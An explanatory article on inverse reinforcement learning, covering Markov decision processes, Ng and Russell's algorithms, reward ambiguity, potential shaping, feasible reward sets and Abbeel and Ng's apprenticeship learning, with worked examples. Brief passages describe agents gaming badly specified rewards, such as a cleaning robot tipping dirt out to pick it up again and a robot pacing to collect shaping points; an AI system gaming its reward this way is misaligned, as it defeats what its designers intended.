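# Inverse reinforcement learning and its use in robots

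## What is the inverse problem in reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a numerical measure of success, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes reinforcement learning as a map from a reward function to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that map.

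The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Engineers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres and to predict the routes of taxi drivers (Arora and Doshi, 2021, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*). Much of the interest comes from the hope that a robot with an inferred reward can act well in situations nobody has demonstrated, and that the reward will show what the demonstrator values. A small household task can introduce the few reinforcement learning concepts behind both hopes.

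### A robot with a cup of coffee

A robot has to carry a full cup from the kitchen counter to the table, and a rug lies in between. Crossing the rug takes one move but causes a spill one time in ten. Going through the hall takes two moves and never causes a spill.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The first two are a set of states (counter, hall, table, spill) and a set of actions (cross the rug, go round). The third is the dynamics, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. The fourth is the reward function, which gives a number to each state, or to each state and action. Here it gives −1 for each step at the counter or in the hall, 10 for the table and −20 for a spill, and the task ends at the table or with the spill. The fifth is the discount factor γ,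 a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, and in this example γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy. The best achievable value, V, satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

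V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over actions a of [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. A state is worth its own reward plus the discounted expected worth of the state the best action leads to. The table is worth 10 and the spill −20. The hall is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. From the counter, going round is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 and crossing the rug is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20)) = 5.3, so the best policy is to go round.

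That result depends on both the reward and the discount factor. If the penalty for a spill is only 5, crossing is worth 6.65 and becomes the better choice. If the penalty stays at 20 but γ falls to 0.6, crossing is worth 3.2 and going round only 2, because the second move delays reaching the table.

For larger problems, a computer does this arithmetic. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. An algorithm can start from any guess at V and approach the solution by repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side. Unless actions tie, the best policy always picks the same action in a given state. This is a problem when the observed agent is a person, because people do not always act the same way in the same situation.

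The calculation for the cup used known probabilities, which a robot in a real kitchen usually lacks. Some reinforcement learning methods manage without them, by trial and error. The best-known, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. (For the cup, Q is 5.3 for crossing from the counter and 6.2 for going round.) After each move, the algorithm adds the reward just received to γ times the best estimate for the new state, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that the estimates converge on the true values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state, so the algorithm usually picks a random action a small fraction of the time. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a robot can rarely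 store one number per state, and engineers instead fit a function such as a neural network to estimate the values.

### What Russell asked

Suppose somebody watches the robot go round by the hall, day after day, without knowing its reward function. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the observer know everything except x, the number that the reward function gives to a spill. Crossing is worth −1 + 0.9 × (9 + 0.1x) and going round is worth 6.2, so if the robot is acting optimally, x must be −10 or lower. If the observer later sees the robot cross a thinner rug, which causes a spill only one time in twenty, the same reasoning puts x at −30 or higher. The behaviour places x between −30 and −10, but many values in that range fit equally well, as do other reward functions of quite different shape.

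Russell set out the general problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page abstract for a conference on learning theory. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

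Each of these items guards against a particular mistake. A robot whose camera misses the rug will drive across it however large the penalty for spills, and an observer who doesn't know what the camera picked up will wrongly conclude that the robot is indifferent to spills. A robot whose wheels are too small to climb the edge of the rug will go around it whatever its reward, so an observer without a model of its body will mistake the detour for caution. The variety of circumstances mattered in the example because the observer needed a second rug to put a lower limit on x.

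Later formal definitions require fewer inputs but make more assumptions. Arora and Doshi define IRL as finding the reward that best explains a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given a Markov decision process with the reward missing. This definition omits sensory inputs because the standard model assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in. Classical methods also assume that the dynamics are known. The earlier goal was to find the reward that the agent is in fact optimising, which may differ from the one that best explains the trajectories.

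### Why anyone wants the reward

Russell had two uses in mind for inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000) took up both in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they formulated the problem using Markov decision processes and offered three algorithms for it.

One use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is to study animal behaviour. Biologists had modelled foraging bees and singing birds as reinforcement learners, but such a model needs a reward, which can't be observed directly. A bee that passes over a rich flower may be weighing nectar against distance or danger, and a modeller who guesses those weights has assumed part of what the study was meant to find out. IRL estimates the reward from data instead.

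The other use is to build machines that learn a skill from an expert, called apprenticeship learning. For some tasks, such as chess, the reward is easy to write down, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust contrast this with jobs such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody has an obvious formula. Driving is the standard example of such a job. A driver wants several things at once, and Abbeel and Ng observe in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it may be hard to specify exactly how to trade them off. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 whenever the car brings its speed closer to that of the car ahead and −1 whenever the gap in speed widens. This leaves out the distances to the cars in front and behind, and each addition means another round of tuning. Hand-written rewards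 can also go wrong in unforeseen ways. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every bit of dirt it picks up scores highest by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again. It is often easier to get a recording of somebody doing the job well than to write a formula for the reward.

These two uses set different standards of success. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir distinguish between wanting to know the reward itself and wanting a good policy. A biologist who recovers the wrong reward has failed, even if it reproduces every flight of the bee. An engineer whose robot carries cups safely may not care whether the penalty for a spill is −15 or −25. Russell has since proposed a more ambitious version of the scientific use, in which machines might learn human values by watching people, so that a household robot would know not to cook the cat without being told.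 The engineer's standard is too low for that purpose, because the demonstrations may never have involved a cat.

Demonstrating a task is not always a sensible way to tell a robot what you want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning. Telling the robot this is far easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches. In its basic form, IRL assumes that the person is pursuing the reward without trying to teach the robot.

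### Reward or policy?

The obvious way to make a robot do what an expert does is to copy the expert's actions without modelling a reward. This is called behavioural cloning. The engineer records pairs of states and actions, treats each action as the right answer for its state, and trains a model to predict it, as one would train a model to label photographs. The method does not assume that the expert is optimising anything, and it does not require solving a Markov decision process.

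Ng and Russell justify the harder route by arguing that the reward function, rather than the policy, is the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task. They present this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning as a whole, not a theorem. Succinctness is the easiest of these claims to check. If the kitchen floor is a grid of 10,000 squares, a policy needs an entry for every square, while the reward in the example consists of three numbers, one each for time, the table and a spill. In chess the difference is far larger. But the reward is short because it doesn't specify how to act. To turn it into behaviour, the robot needs the dynamics and must solve the Bellman equation. According to Rawat and Rust, each pass over the states takes a number of operations that grows with the square of the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of continuous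 quantities that describe the robot and its surroundings. Most IRL methods have to solve the problem again for each candidate reward.

The claim about robustness and transfer goes back to Russell's abstract, and Arora and Doshi explain it. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the way actions take effect, can make a learned policy useless, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies, and if the environment gains new states, it needs only an extension to cover them. In the kitchen, suppose somebody replaces the rug with one that causes a spill only once in a hundred crossings. A robot that has copied "go round" keeps going round, while one that has the reward, with −20 for a spill, recalculates, finds that crossing is now worth 7.73 against 6.2 for going round, and crosses. This advantage depends on the robot having the right reward. A penalty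 of −200, which fits the original detours just as well, would still send it round by the hall.

Copying can also fail even when the environment stays the same. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, learned from recordings of human drivers. The drivers stayed close to the middle of the road, so the recordings held no examples of how to get back from the edge. Small errors therefore compound. A slightly wrong turn takes the van to a position just outside those in the recordings, where the network steers less reliably, and its next error takes the van further out.

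A cloned policy's errors can grow much faster than the length of its run. Suppose the policy makes a mistake once in a thousand steps while it stays in familiar states. If it recovered at once from every mistake, it would average 0.1 mistakes in a run of 100 steps and 0.2 in a run of 200. If the first mistake instead led into unfamiliar states where every later action was also wrong, the average would rise to about 5 wrong steps in 100 and about 19 in 200, so doubling the length would nearly quadruple the errors. For a small error rate ε and a run of T steps, the worst case is roughly εT²/2 wrong steps, compared with εT if mistakes were independent. Many systems do better than the worst case because they can recover from some mistakes, as when a van that drifts a little drifts back.

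One remedy, DAgger (2011), involves no reward. The engineer lets the cloned policy run, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This works, but the expert must stay on call and be able to give the right action for situations he or she would never have entered. Inferring a reward is another remedy. A van with a reward value for being near the edge and a model of its own steering can plan its way back to the middle, even if no driver ever showed it how. But that value may be wrong, because it was inferred from recordings in which the van never went near the edge.

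### Earlier versions of the question

Engineers in control theory, which covers the design of regulators and autopilots, were asking how to infer an objective from behaviour more than three decades before Russell's abstract. Rawat and Rust trace the question to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, although Kalaba and Bellman (1963) had already asked, in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index corresponds to the reward, except that the controller usually minimises it.

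Kalman solved the problem completely for a narrow class of systems. The machine under control had to respond linearly and in the same way at all times, the control law had to be linear and constant, and the controller had to be able to measure every state variable. There could be only one control variable, and the cost had to be quadratic, so that doubling an error quadrupled its cost. Kalman wanted to test designs, not to infer anyone's wishes. Engineers had many control laws that worked, and his paper gave explicit conditions under which such a law is the best possible for some cost of this kind. Arora and Doshi describe inverse optimal control as a search for the mapping from states to actions, without necessarily recovering any hidden reward. That description does not match Kalman's problem, in which the mapping is given and the cost is unknown. NASA-funded work from the same period applied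 the question to people. It assumed that a human operator at manual controls was acting optimally and tried to compute by what criterion.

Economists have also worked on this problem. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to the economist Fedor Iskhakov's notes on the model, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. This is a Markov decision process in which mileage is the main state variable. A new engine costs a lot now, while an old one costs more to run and may fail later. Rust looked for the costs that would make Zurcher's recorded decisions most probable.

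To do so, Rust had to explain why buses with the same mileage were treated differently, since an optimal policy never randomises. He assumed that Zurcher also saw things about each bus that were missing from the data, so that deliberate choices look partly random from outside. The estimation runs in two loops. The outer loop sets the costs, and the inner loop solves the Bellman equation for those costs and calculates how probable each of Zurcher's decisions would have been. The outer loop then adjusts the costs and the process repeats. Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead or was myopic, which here means having a discount factor of zero. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reran the twelve original estimates and the six main tests of that question, after resolving discrepancies in how the original study and later archives had processed the data.

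Rust wanted to model investment from the bottom up, starting from the decisions of the person who makes them, not to build a machine that would replace engines the way Zurcher did. Economists who work this way estimate people's preferences to predict what they will do under conditions that have not yet occurred, and whether they will be better off. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. A team of economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust liken behavioural cloning to what economists call reduced-form models, which only summarise past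 behaviour. Such models can forecast the effect of a tax change when the historical record contains enough similar changes, but the Danish tax had hardly varied.

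## How much does perfectly rational behaviour reveal about a reward?

The observer in the kitchen knew the whole reward except the number for a spill, and could not determine even that. In the simplest case Ng and Russell studied, the observer starts with no knowledge of the reward but knows everything else: the dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's action in every state. The demonstrator never makes a mistake. No biologist or engineer will have data this good, so whatever stays unknown here will also stay unknown after any number of recordings of the same behaviour in the same surroundings.

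### A test for optimal behaviour

Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward R depends only on the state. To keep the notation short, rename the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state has the name a1. (Turning left in one state and turning right in another can both be a1.) Ng and Russell proved that the policy of always taking a1 is optimal exactly when

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

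Here R is a column of numbers, one reward per state. P_a is a square matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of moving from s to each state under action a, so every row adds up to 1. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, γ is the discount factor, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The inequality must hold in each state. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities.

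The proof needs only the Bellman equation. For the demonstrator's policy, this is V = R + γP_a1 V, where V is the column of state values. Moving both V terms to one side gives (I − γP_a1)V = R. Because γ is below 1, I − γP_a1 is invertible, so V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R. The inverse equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, whose entries are the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state.

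A policy is optimal exactly when no other action in any state has a higher value, so R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state must be at least as high for a1 as for any other action a. The agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so that term cancels. Dividing by γ leaves P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, and substituting the formula for V gives the condition. If every inequality is strict, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one.

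If R = 0, the left-hand side is zero under any dynamics, and the condition holds. Every policy earns the same total reward, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. The same is true of any constant reward if the task never ends. (If the task can end, a positive reward per step encourages the agent to prolong it, and a negative one encourages the agent to finish sooner.) An observer can therefore never rule out, from behaviour alone, that the demonstrator doesn't care what happens.

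### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose a demonstrator can be in one of two rooms, left or right, and has two buttons. "Go" moves it to the other room and "stay" keeps it where it is. It presses "go" in the left room and "stay" in the right one, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The problem is to infer the reward in each room from these choices.

The demonstrator's action a1 always leads to the right room, so both rows of P_a1 are (0, 1). The other button always leads to the left room, so both rows of P_a are (1, 0). The inverse matrix has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10), which gives these values:

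V_left = r_left + 9 r_right

V_right = 10 r_right

In either room, the condition is 10 r_right ≥ r_left + 9 r_right. This simplifies to r_right ≥ r_left, so the reward in the right room must be at least as large as the reward in the left.

A pair of room rewards fits the policy exactly when it satisfies this inequality. A reward of 0 on the left and 1 on the right fits, and so do (−100, −3), (5, 5.01) and (0, 0). Knowing an optimal policy completely therefore rules out half of the possible rewards.

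With only two rooms, this ambiguity is fairly harmless. Any pair with r_right above r_left comes from (0, 1) by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, and neither operation changes which policy is best. The ambiguity is worse with a third room, an attic. Suppose there are three buttons, "left", "right" and "attic", each of which leads to the room of that name from anywhere, and the demonstrator always presses "right". The same calculation gives r_right ≥ r_left and r_right ≥ r_attic, but it doesn't determine how the left room compares with the attic. The demonstrator may like the attic almost as much as the right room, or may dread it. If the right room is locked, a robot choosing for the demonstrator has no basis for picking between the other two.

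Some behaviour reveals even less about the reward. If the demonstrator in the two-room example presses "go" in both rooms, pacing to and fro forever, the condition requires V_right ≥ V_left in one room and V_left ≥ V_right in the other, which forces r_left = r_right. Only constant room rewards explain the pacing, and those explain any behaviour. A reward for the action itself, such as a point for each press of "go", would also explain the pacing, but the observer can infer it only if they allowed for such rewards beforehand.

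### Picking one reward by linear programming

A robot can't act on half a plane of candidate rewards. Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy, and they dealt with it by adding preferences of their own. Their method solves a linear programme, which means maximising a linear expression under linear inequalities, a task that standard software handles efficiently. It looks for the R that maximises

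Σ over states s of min over a ≠ a1 of [ (P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ] − λ Σ |R(s)|

where P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no entry may exceed a limit R_max in size.

Apart from a factor γ, the first sum adds up the margin in each state, which is the gap between the value of the demonstrator's action and the value of the next-best one. When the margin is large, any single departure from the demonstrated policy loses a lot of value. The limit R_max is necessary because doubling all rewards doubles the margin, which could otherwise grow forever. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises large rewards and favours solutions that are zero in most states. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a threshold for λ above which the solution is R = 0, and recommends a value just below it, which gives the simplest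 reward that isn't zero everywhere.

In the two-room example with a limit of 1, the programme maximises 2(r_right − r_left) − λ(|r_left| + |r_right|). For any λ below 2 it returns −1 for the left room and 1 for the right, and for any λ above 2 it returns zero for both. If the true reward is (0, 1), the programme has given the left room a negative reward that it doesn't really have. This does no harm here, since (−1, 1) is (0, 1) doubled and shifted down by 1. With the attic added and λ between 1.5 and 3, the programme returns 1 for the right room and 0 for each of the others. That makes the left room and the attic equally good, although the demonstrator has never shown indifference between them. They tie because the margin counts only the better of the two rejected rooms and the penalty pulls both towards zero.

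More observation would not help to choose between the rewards that pass the optimality test, because they are all compatible with exactly the same behaviour. Preferring a large margin means assuming that the demonstrator cares a good deal about each decision. A commuter who takes the faster of two routes may be saving only half a minute, and a program that maximises the margin will exaggerate how much that half-minute matters. Using the penalty means assuming that few states matter in themselves, which suits chess better than driving. Jordan Alexander reports in *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) that Ng and Russell noted that other heuristics might be useful.

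Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the margin and the penalty as choices Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution, and propose a different rule. It requires a margin of at least 1 in every state, then minimises the sum of the absolute rewards. For the two rooms, this rule gives a tie between (0, 1), (−1, 0) and every point on the line between them.

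They were mainly concerned with the dynamics, which an observer usually has to estimate from data. They wanted a guarantee that a reward computed with the estimated dynamics would still make the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true ones, and they found none in earlier work. Their own guarantee requires a number of samples that grows roughly with n²/β², where n is the number of states and β is a margin that some reward with absolute values adding up to 1 achieves in every state. For the pacing demonstrator, no such reward has a positive margin, so no finite number of samples is enough. The bound is very loose even in favourable cases. For the original two rooms and a 5% risk of failure, it requires more than 13 million samples. They report that in their experiments the new rule was better than the linear programme at producing rewards that pass the optimality test under the true dynamics.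 They guarantee only that the reward passes this test, so it may still be far from the demonstrator's own.

Linear programming does have the practical advantage of being convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) discusses a convex formulation of IRL. It states that most approaches lead to nonconvex problems, which is a difficulty when robustness and reproducibility are critical. Two laboratories that solve the same convex problem will agree on the best reward's score, but their agreement isn't evidence that the demonstrator is pursuing that reward.

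### From a full policy to a few recordings

For problems with continuous states, Ng and Russell's second algorithm builds the reward from features, measurable properties of a state such as speed or distance to an obstacle:

R(s) = α1 φ1(s) + α2 φ2(s) + … + αd φd(s)

The reward R is a weighted sum of features, α1φ1 + … + αdφd. The engineer chooses the features φ, and the algorithm searches for the weights α, each between −1 and 1. If Vi is a policy's value when φi is the only reward, the policy's value under R is α1V1 + … + αdVd. The problem therefore stays linear in the unknown weights.

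The optimality condition now applies to infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks only a finite sample of them. The features may also be so crude that only weights of zero make the demonstrator's policy optimal. The algorithm therefore allows violations of the condition but gives them double weight. It puts each gap in value, x, through a function p(x), which equals x when the demonstrator's action is better and 2x when it is worse. Fischer notes that the factor of 2 was a heuristic choice.

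The third algorithm drops the assumption that the observer knows the policy, and works from recorded trajectories. It needs a simulator and a method for finding the best policy under any given reward. The procedure runs in a loop:

1. For each feature, add up its discounted total along each recording, φi(s0) + γφi(s1) + γ²φi(s2) + …, and average over the recordings. Do the same for a randomly chosen policy in the simulator.
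2. Find the weights that maximise the sum of p(value of the demonstrations − value of the rival), taken over all rival policies so far.
3. Compute the best policy under the new reward, run it in the simulator and add it to the list of rivals.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the reward looks satisfactory.

In the two-room example, let the features be "is in the left room" and "is in the right room". A demonstration that starts on the left has discounted totals of 1 for left and 9 for right. A rival that never leaves the left room has totals of 10 and 0. The difference in value is 9(α_right − α_left), which is largest when α_left is −1 and α_right is 1. The best policy under those weights is to go right and stay there, as the demonstrator does, so another round would not improve them. In larger problems, each new rival scores well in a way the demonstrator did not use, and the next set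 of weights has to make that rival score worse.

The algorithm compares policies only by their total reward from the starting state. It does not check whether each of the demonstrator's actions was optimal, or account for what the demonstrator would have done in states that the recordings never reached.

### Gridworld and mountain car

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on small artificial problems. Shaz-5 gives the settings and repeats the three experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a GitHub repository.

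The first is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts at the lower left and heads for the upper right corner, where the task ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction. Given the policy and the dynamics, the linear programme in Shaz-5's version returned a reward close to the true one. Alexander reproduces the original results for different values of the penalty λ, in which larger values gave simpler rewards.

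In the mountain-car problem, a car has to reach the top of a hill. Its state is its position and velocity, both continuous, and the true reward is −1 per step until it arrives, without discounting. The algorithm had to build a reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. Shaz-5 reports that the result captured the structure of the true reward.

The last experiment tests the trajectory algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in a small square in one corner and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable but gives no measure of error.

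These results are good evidence that the algorithms run and can find sensible rewards, but weaker evidence that they find the true ones, because the experimenters' preferences suited the problems. In the gridworld that Alexander shows, only one square carries a reward, and the penalty favours rewards of that kind. For the mountain car, the experimenters chose features that excluded rewards that depended on velocity. They had also written the true reward for each problem themselves, so they could compare it with the output. An observer of bees or drivers has no known reward to compare with, and can't tell from the data whether λ is too high.

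### Rewards that look different and give the same policy

When rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, far more of them can explain the same behaviour. Designers of reinforcement learning systems encountered this while working in the other direction, from rewards to behaviour. They often give a learner extra rewards to help it learn, a practice called shaping, but these can backfire. A robot that earns a point for each step towards the table, and loses nothing for stepping away, can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

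Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, investigated which changes to a reward leave the best policy as it was. Multiplying by a positive number is one. They showed that a designer can also choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward as follows:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the state that action a leads to. The agent loses the potential of the state it leaves and gains the discounted potential of the state it enters. If the table end of the room has potential 1 and the far end 0, a step towards the table gains 0.9 and the step back loses 1. The step back happens one step later, so that loss is discounted to 0.9, and walking back and forth gains nothing overall.

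Over a whole run, nearly all of these terms cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s1) on entering the second state and loses Φ(s1) one step later, which is discounted to γΦ(s1). Only the first term, −Φ(s0), remains. Potential shaping therefore changes the total of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

For an observer, this invariance is bad news. Suppose the demonstrator's true reward in the two rooms is 1 in the right room and 0 in the left, whichever button it presses. The optimal values are 10 on the right and 9 on the left. Now take these values as the potential:

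- Left room, "go": 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- Right room, "stay": 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
- Left room, "stay": 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9
- Right room, "go": 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9

The new reward is 0 for every action the demonstrator takes and −0.9 for every other action, so being in the right room no longer brings any extra reward. This reward encodes the demonstrator's policy by penalising each departure from it. A robot that maximises it will behave exactly like one rewarded for being in the right room, unless someone rewires the buttons.

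Ng and Russell consider only rewards that depend on the state alone, which excludes this example because r′ differs between the two buttons in the same room. This restriction removes much of the ambiguity, but it is one more assumption about the demonstrator, and people care about how they get somewhere as well as where they end up.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive scaling and potential shaping can alter the optimal policy. An observer of one demonstrator in one known environment can make such assumptions, and so must consider additional rewards that fit the behaviour. In the three-room example, changing the attic's reward from 0.9 to −100 is neither scaling nor shaping, yet the behaviour stays the same. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*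 (2022), differences of scale or shaping can be ignored because they never change the optimal policy, but many other differences do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

### The feasible reward set

Since choosing a single reward depends on arbitrary preferences, some researchers instead try to describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines this set through the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the amount an agent gains by taking action a once in state s and then returning to its policy. A reward is feasible if no action has a positive advantage over the demonstrator's policy.

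An explicit formula generates the whole set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives one for tasks with a fixed number of steps and credits Metelli and colleagues with the version for tasks without end, which for a demonstrator with one action per state amounts to this:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

A(s, a) is 0 for the demonstrator's own action and 0 or more for any other. Any numbers for V and any non-negative numbers for the other entries of A give a reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour. The part with V is potential shaping, with −V as the potential. The other part, −A, shows how much the demonstrator would lose by each mistake. Since a perfectly rational demonstrator never makes those mistakes, the observer learns only that none of them would have been a gain.

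For the two rooms, the formula has two free entries in V and two in A. Here are four of the infinitely many results:

| Reward | Left, "go" | Left, "stay" | Right, "stay" | Right, "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped by the optimal value | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| V = 100 on the left, 0 on the right; A = 0.9 | 100 | 9.1 | 0 | −90.9 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

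The reward in the third row gives an agent a large bonus for leaving the left room, a large penalty for going back, and nothing for simply being in the right room. An agent with this reward presses the same buttons as agents with the other rewards.

To compare rewards of different sizes, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers only rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1. The feasible set is then a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. In the two-room example, it is the line segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). This rule excludes the zero reward but keeps the constant reward (0.5, 0.5), so indifference between the rooms is still a possible explanation for the behaviour.

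Gaps in the data are a further problem because, according to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), earlier definitions of the feasible set assumed a policy for the expert in every state at every stage. Suppose the demonstrator starts in the right room and stays there, so nobody sees which button it would press in the left room. A cautious observer might keep only the room rewards that fit either choice. Both buttons must then be optimal in the left room, which leaves only constant rewards. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves a more general result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the data miss at least one state at every stage, the only rewards that satisfy the old definition whatever the expert does in the missing states have a trivial form, so the set of such rewards is a poor target for learning.

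Observers can narrow the set of possible rewards if they have information beyond a single optimal policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that watching less competent agents with the same goal can shrink the set significantly. Suppose a novice never leaves the left room, and the observer knows that the novice collects at most 4.5 less discounted reward than the expert. The shortfall is 9(r_right − r_left), so the reward in the right room can be at most 0.5 higher than in the left. The expert's behaviour alone could not give this upper limit, but the observer must get the figure of 4.5 from something other than the two agents' behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites other work that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

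## Can a robot match a demonstrator without finding the true reward?

An engineer who wants a robot to perform as well as an expert may not need to know which of the feasible rewards is the expert's own. It is enough for the robot's policy to earn nearly the same total as the expert's under every reward the expert might have. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The algorithm computes a series of candidate rewards, but its guarantee covers only how well the robot performs, not whether any of those rewards is the expert's own.

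### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume, as Ng and Russell did for continuous problems, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The engineer knows the features φ, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but not the weights w. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features that the policy can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s0) + γφ(s1) + γ²φ(s2) + … ]

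With k features, a policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are a list of k numbers, and its expected return is their weighted sum, w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same expected return whatever the weights are.

Policies with similar feature expectations earn similar returns. Suppose a driver has two features, being in the right-hand lane and being in contact with another car, and γ is 0.9, so that each total lies between 0 and 10. The driver's feature expectations are (5.0, 0.4) and the robot's are (4.7, 0.8). The gap between them is (0.3, −0.4), and its length is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

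|w · μ(driver) − w · μ(robot)| ≤ ‖w‖ × 0.5.

For any weight vector of length at most 1, the driver's and robot's returns differ by at most 0.5. They are equal for weights of (0.8, 0.6). The worst case is (0.6, −0.8), where the driver's return is 2.68 and the robot's is 2.18. In general, if two feature expectations are within ε of each other, the returns are also within ε for every such weight vector.

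The robot in this example spends twice as long in contact with other cars as the driver does, yet it still counts as close under the bound. If contact matters ten times as much, giving weights of (0.6, −8), the driver earns −0.2 and the robot −3.58. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the weight vector is now about 8 long and the permitted gap grows to about 4. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, object that the guarantee is useful only if the engineer has scaled the features to suit the demonstrator's true reward. They show that when one feature is on the wrong scale, the return of a robot within ε of the expert can fall without limit as a fraction of the expert's return.

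### How the algorithm works

Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories, this one starts from an arbitrary policy and alternates between choosing weights and computing the best policy for them. However, it chooses the weights differently and has a definite stopping point. In each round it finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is ε or less, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the best policy for those weights to its list and begins another round.

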